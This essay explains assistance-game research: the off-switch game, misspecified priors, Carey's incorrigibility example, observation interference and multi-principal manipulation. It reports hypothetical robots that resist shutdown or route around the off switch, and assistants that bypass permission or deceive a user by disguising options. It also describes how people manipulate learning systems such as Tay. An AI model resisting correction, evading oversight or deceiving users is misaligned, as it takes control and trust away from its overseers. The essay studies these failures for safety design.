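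Bounded optimality shifts the difficulty of finding the best program from the robot to its designer. For a single fixed game, the designer can spend months calculating the robot's half of the best pair and then store it as a table, which needs only three entries for the robot that makes office supplies. A household robot encounters new people, goals and kitchens, so it needs a general method, which is subject to the 63% limit.

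### A chess player with the right goal

Hadfield-Menell ran into a related problem when he tried to define alignment for limited machines. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he says alignment is easy to define for two perfectly rational agents with full information, who are aligned if they rank the alternatives in the same order. He and his colleagues didn't know how to define it for an agent that falls short of this ideal, and he uses a chess program to explain why.

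The chess program is supposed to win for its owner. It recognises a win correctly and searches three moves ahead, so it always finds a checkmate within that range. In most positions no checkmate is that close, and the program has to compare positions by a heuristic, a rough score such as the total value of its pieces. If somebody has chosen the heuristic to make it lose, for instance by scoring positions higher when it has fewer pieces, the program gives away its queen even though its goal is still correct. Hadfield-Menell points out that his original description, which suggested an aligned but weak player, left out the heuristic that determines how well the program really plays. He then imagines working out all its moves in advance and storing them in a table. The table plays exactly the same chess, although it contains no goal and does no searching.

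Perry suggests measuring alignment by how far a system achieves what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell objects that, by this measure, no system could be aligned with an impossible goal. He adds that asking how well a program maximises a reward function sounds to him like the ordinary question of whether its policy is optimal.

Bounded optimality answers part of his question, because it compares the program with the best one for the same machine. Suppose the best program for this computer would win 60% of its games, an ordinary piece-counting program wins 55%, and the sabotaged program wins 5%. The computer's limits account for 40 points of each program's shortfall from a perfect record. The rest of the shortfall is only 5 points for the ordinary program but 55 for the sabotaged one. The same comparison works for the table of stored moves, and an impossible goal no longer counts against the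 program, because the best program can't achieve it either.

But the comparison doesn't distinguish a program that works against its owner from one that is merely bad at chess. A program that moves at random might also win 5% of its games. Running the programs on a faster computer would separate some of these cases. A search that reaches the end of every game never needs the heuristic, so with enough time the sabotaged program would play perfectly, while the random one would not improve. A program with the wrong goal would get better at achieving that goal. But no real computer is nearly fast enough to search chess this way, and a slightly deeper search might only help the sabotaged program find more ways to lose its pieces. The owner therefore gains little from knowing that the goal in the code is correct.

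The same question applies to the AssistanceZero assistant. It trains on rewards calculated from the true goal, but with a real person it must rely on its network's guesses, which influence its behaviour much as a heuristic influences a chess program's. *AssistanceZero* also tested the assistant without the search, letting the network choose each move directly. It did just as well with a simulated human, building about 27% of the house either way. In use it can therefore resemble the table of stored moves, and its owner would have to judge it by how it behaves with the people and goals it encounters.

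## The assumptions of a visible world, a correct prior and a single human

With unlimited computing power, we could find the best pair of strategies for the game the designers wrote down, but that may not be the game people are playing. Hadfield-Menell says on AXRP that the assistance game we face isn't CIRL, because it has "multiple people, non-stationary rewards, partial information up the wazoo". Even if rewards are stable, each player may see only part of the world, and the robot may have several people to serve. CIRL also assumes that the robot's prior is correct, meaning that it matches P₀, the distribution from which chance draws θ.

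### Possibilities the robot never considered

A prior with the wrong weights does limited harm if it gives the true θ some probability. Suppose a robot gives the true θ a probability of 1%, and everything the human does is twice as likely under the true θ as under any alternative. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each action, so the true θ is more likely than not after seven actions, and the odds reach 165 to 1 after fourteen. If the robot gives the true θ a probability of zero, that probability stays at zero whatever the human does. Nothing in the robot's calculation reveals the omission, because its probabilities still add up to one, and it grows confident of whichever wrong hypothesis fits the evidence best.

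In practice, the prior often lacks the right hypothesis because the system lacks a feature that matters to the human. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it. Suppose a video's value to a user is the number of minutes she watches minus twice the number she regrets. She watches a video of a celebrity quarrel for 30 minutes and regrets 20 of them, so its value is −10. She watches a cookery video for 12 minutes and regrets none, so its value is 12. A recommender that records only minutes watched ranks the quarrel higher, and more data will make its estimates of the viewing times more certain without changing the ranking. If she starts choosing the cookery video, the system can infer that she made a mistake or that she dislikes long videos, but not that she regretted watching the quarrel.

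Hadfield-Menell says that companies do discover such side effects and start measuring them, but that both steps take a long time. He would estimate the prior from data for a product with many users, and include as many reward functions as possible for a worst-case safety analysis. But with a broader prior, the human must supply more information before the robot becomes useful.

A robot can sometimes detect that all its hypotheses are wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses "situational confidence" for this, a measure of how well any of the robot's hypotheses can explain the person's behaviour. The paper points out that tracking uncertainty isn't enough, since it only compares the hypotheses with one another.

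Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and is unsure only how high to hold it. Its owner pushes it sideways, away from her laptop, and happens to lift it a little. The push fits "hold it high" better than "hold it low" by half a point. If the robot treats her as a careful Boltzmann-rational person, with β = 5, it multiplies the odds on "high" by e^2.5, or about 12. But a sideways push is a strange way to ask for either height. If the robot therefore lowers β to 0.2, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

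In the experiments in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), robots that learned cautiously in this way drew far fewer unintended lessons from irrelevant corrections and still learned from relevant ones. But they didn't find out what the person wanted. That would require adding the missing feature, and a single push is very little evidence for identifying it.

### The off-switch game

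The prior matters most when a robot is about to do harm and somebody wants to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a small CIRL game. A robot can take an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human, who knows what the action is worth to her, either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

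Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. (The belief has the same two-outcome form in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).) Then

acting at once: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4

deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

The robot gains 2 points by deferring to the human, because the human uses the off switch only when the action is bad. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, deferring could never beat the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

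Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability p. Deferring earns

2.4(1 − p) − 2p = 2.4 − 4.4p

which falls below 0.4 when p exceeds about 0.45. Some robots ought to stop deferring at that point. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

The same calculation goes wrong if the prior is wrong. A robot whose prior excludes the bad case expects 4 from acting and 4(1 − p) from deferring. By its own estimate, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else, even if the action is actually disastrous. Even a robot that is only 95% sure the action is good stops deferring once p exceeds about 6%. If the true probability is 60% and the human errs one time in ten, this robot acts alone and gets an average reward of 0.4, when deferring would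 have given it 1.96.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the gain from deferring as

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

The slope is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

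Designers can't get safe behaviour simply by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then can't tell which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, the human and robot got the highest reward when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Excess uncertainty reduced the reward more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where else the robot can get information, as well as on how well calibrated it is. On AXRP, Daniel Filan raises a similar concern about a robot that has already learned all it can from human behaviour, since it would learn nothing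 new from an order to stop. Such a robot has probably found the true θ if that was among its hypotheses, but otherwise it is equally confident in a wrong answer.

### Robots with a bug

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly this can end. In his game θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the human knows which. The robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that such an error is possible. Even if the human tells it θ perfectly, the results are:

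| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working robot (90%) | Risky path, 2 | Safe path, 1 |
| Faulty robot (10%) | Risky path, 2 | Risky path, −50 |

The disaster happens in only 5% of games, but it reduces the average by 2.5 points, to −1.05. Adding an option to shut down doesn't help. When the human orders the faulty robot to stop, it expects 54 from going on and 0 from stopping, so it goes on, even though it may understand that θ is 1.

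Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order helps. The human can then always recommend the safe path and order a shutdown if the robot takes the other one. She gets 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works, it takes that route and she again loses 50.

Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then it stops even when it is working properly, so the human gains nothing. The second gives it a reward for shutting down that exactly equals what it expected to get by continuing, so that it has no reason to prefer either. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

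Carey's game is consistent with the off-switch theorem, because the theorem assumes that the robot's belief about the action's value is correct. Checking the robot's model against human behaviour may not reveal an error in that belief. In one scheme, the robot obeys for a trial period and takes over only if it has predicted the human's choices accurately. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It sees the human choose "the action" every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, takes over, and performs the bad action. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify, works even if the rest of the system contains large errors, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it.

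Later writers have mostly accepted his point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites it as showing that a system may resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of errors in the robot's model to future work.

On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell answers a similar worry from Filan, who would prefer a robot that stops when told to, without first calculating whether it should. He describes experiments with Smitha Milli on a repeated game in which a human recommends one of ten actions in every round. A robot that weighed the human's advice against its own estimate earned more than one that always obeyed, as long as it had the right features. Extra, irrelevant features did no lasting harm. But a robot with missing features could end up "confidently wrong", and with enough of them missing it might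 disobey in the first round. He concludes that it makes sense for a robot to weigh advice in this way when its designers are confident they have found the relevant features, as with a self-driving car, but that otherwise it should simply defer, at least for a long initial period.

Suppose the robot in the off-switch example is 95% confident and the human errs one time in ten. Forcing the robot to defer loses 0.16 points if the 95% is right, and gains 1.56 if the right figure is 60%. The designers should therefore force it to defer if they think there is more than about a 9% chance that the right figure is 60%. They could instead build that doubt into the robot's prior, and it would then defer without being forced. But they can't build in doubt about a mistake they haven't thought of, which is the best argument for Carey's separate module.

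Some recent proposals give the off switch a value that doesn't depend on the rest of θ. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop, with the same utility whatever task the robot is helping with. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to make an assistant accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. It includes a formal test of whether an order to stop would turn the assistant off. A sign error in one of these utilities could still be disastrous, but programmers would have much less to check than in a prior over everything people care about.

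The definition of joint rationality averages over P₀, so it is only as good as P₀. Carey's game has an optimal joint policy that a working robot can follow, but the faulty robot is following its half of the optimal policy for a different game.

### What the human can't see

In CIRL both players see the whole state of the world. But a person who asks an AI assistant to search the web usually sees a summary, not the pages behind it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* therefore gives each player separate observations. An assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effect on the world.

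In some cases a helpful assistant does not interfere in this way. Suppose an assistant installs a program on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the program is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best to give up and earn 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and they earn 0.5 on average. Here the best assistant reveals its own failures, whereas RLHF can reward a system for hiding them. The paper proves that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

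An assistant with private information may need to interfere with what the human observes. Suppose a programmer asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only some of them work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work but can't send her a message, so its best option is to delete the versions that don't. Each deletion removes information when considered on its own. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions work. The paper proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if we judge interference by the assistant's whole policy rather than by each action. It also proves that an assistant that can communicate freely with her doesn't need to delete anything.

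A small calculation shows why talking is better. In the paper's experiments a human chooses one of five products. Each has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality and the assistant sees some or all of the other. The assistant can only hide products. If it sees its quality for all five and hides the worst, and she always picks the best-looking of those left, the average values are:

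| Products hidden | Average value of her choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.38 |
| 2 or 3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.33 |
| None, but they share everything they know | 1.48 |

The assistant can pass on some of what it knows by hiding a few products, but if it hides four, none of the human's own knowledge is used. In the experiments, assistants with more private information gained more from hiding products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which made the choice for her.

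Another of the paper's examples is harder to defend. A programmer is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics processors, and it doesn't know which kind she prefers. It can disguise one of the two computers as a graphics machine and see which she picks. If she simply picks whatever looks best, this deception is part of the assistant's best response. It becomes unnecessary if she can tell the assistant what she likes. (The paper's remaining reason for interference is human error, as in the earlier case where a Boltzmann-rational person chose better when she knew only an average.)

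None of these assistants is hostile, since each maximises the human's reward. The paper avoids the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less precise ones. Knowing the policy is a lot to expect of her, and a user who doesn't know it can't tell an assistant that hides unsuitable software from one that hides its mistakes. The paper suggests that assistants could tell users when they are withholding something and let users override them.

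Partial information also weakens the case for an off switch. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether a piece of code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
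| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and they earn 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The best assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. If it could tell her the type of code, she could make every decision and they would earn 2.

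Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. When the human lacks some of that knowledge, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less, and so can letting the two exchange a few messages. Designers who want an assistant that accepts correction therefore can't assume that more information or communication will always help. An optimal joint policy still exists in all these games because the players share a reward, but it no longer guarantees that the assistant defers.

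### Several people, one robot

With more than one human, the shared reward itself disappears. Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, have a robot that makes one pot of something every morning. To Ana, coffee is worth 10 and tea 4. To Ben, coffee is worth nothing and tea 5. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give the robot a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's rewards into one number. The rule decides what the robot should make:

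| Rule | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the rewards | 10 | 9 |
| Take the reward of whoever does worse | 0 | 4 |
| Scale each person's rewards to total 1, then add them up | 0.71 | 1.29 |

The first rule favours coffee and the other two favour tea. The robot can't learn which rule is right by watching Ana and Ben. It can't even tell from their choices whether Ana's 10 is really twice Ben's 5, because caring more and choosing more carefully look the same.

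Ana and Ben also have a reason to mislead the robot, because each wants the best result for themselves rather than the highest total. Under the first rule, Ben can claim that tea is worth 7 points to him. The robot then makes tea, which gives him 5 points instead of none and reduces the true total from 10 to 9.

The same thing happens when the robot learns from behaviour. Suppose it sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that people choose for themselves while it watches. Ana wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 22, so the honest average is 20. If Ben chooses 26 instead, the average is 22. In a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give the general recipe for N people. The liar should aim for a demonstration equal to

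N × (what he wants) − (the sum of the others' demonstrations)

They show that a computer can quickly find the closest behaviour a person can manage, even with many features and a complicated environment. Their real-world illustration is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments by feeding it extreme examples.

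Both papers apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows that a cleverer rule won't remove the problem. If a procedure involves no chance and gives everyone a best strategy whatever the others do, it must either let one person decide or limit the possible results to two. Ana and Ben could vote honestly between coffee and tea, but adding cocoa would bring back the incentive to manipulate.

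Gibbard's theorem applies when people care only about what the robot eventually does. Fickinger and colleagues avoid it by assuming that people also care about the demonstration itself. If Ben has to live at 26 degrees while the robot watches, lying is uncomfortable. If his discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 22 degrees, he cares equally about the two periods, and Ana is honest, he does best to choose 22.8 degrees, and the robot settles on 20.4. The December paper also proves that honesty is always best if rewards are whole numbers no larger than M and people care more than M times as much about the demonstration as about the robot's later behaviour. A lie then loses at least one point in the demonstration, which outweighs the M points at most that it could gain later.

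But the robot may not learn enough from honest demonstrations. Suppose Ana values coffee at 10, tea at 9 and cocoa at 0, while Ben values cocoa at 10, tea at 9 and coffee at 0. Tea has by far the highest total, but neither makes it when choosing alone. The July paper proves that a robot that watches several people choose perfectly and then commits to one option can keep losing reward in every later round, although it would lose nothing with a single person. The paper's remedy is for the robot to carry out a person's choice only the first time she makes it, so that Ana has to reveal that tea is her second choice.

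Newer research seeks similar protection when training language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers annotators who misreport their preferences to influence the finished model, and also defines a looser standard under which an annotator may gain slightly by lying. It aims to maximise average welfare, assuming the annotators represent the population. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) surveys other ways to encourage truthful reports and weight the people who make them.

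### Joint rationality without a rule

Once somebody chooses a social welfare function, joint rationality is defined again. Each person's policy depends on her own θ, the robot's policy depends on what it sees, and the best combination of policies has the highest expected welfare. With one human, the optimal pair is also an equilibrium, but with several people the optimal combination need not be. Ben, for example, can gain by departing from his part, so individually rational people may not do what is rational for the group.

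Without a rule, we can apply only a weaker standard, which is to reject any result that is worse than another for somebody and better for nobody. In the flat, that rules out an empty pot but doesn't rank coffee against tea.

We also can't take whatever the players settle on as the definition. Suppose the heating dial runs from 10 to 26 degrees, and Ana and Ben each exaggerate in response to the other. Ana ends up at 10 and Ben at 26, and neither can gain by changing their setting. The robot then sets the heating to 18, midway between the two, which is exactly what Ana wanted. She gets it because of where the manufacturer put the ends of the dial.

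Developers who train a reward model on many people's preferences apply a rule for combining them, even if they never state one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual way of fitting a reward model, given unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough model, ranks replies by the Borda rule, a voting method. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B. With only these two replies, A ranks first. Now suppose there is also a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. A still beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its score is 0.6. B beats A in 40% of comparisons and its own paraphrase in all of them, so its score is 0.7, and the reward model now ranks B above A.

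Many developers first replace each set of comparisons with the majority's verdict. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals a reply beats by majority vote. A beats two rivals and B beats one, so the model now learns to prefer A, even though the annotators' opinions haven't changed.
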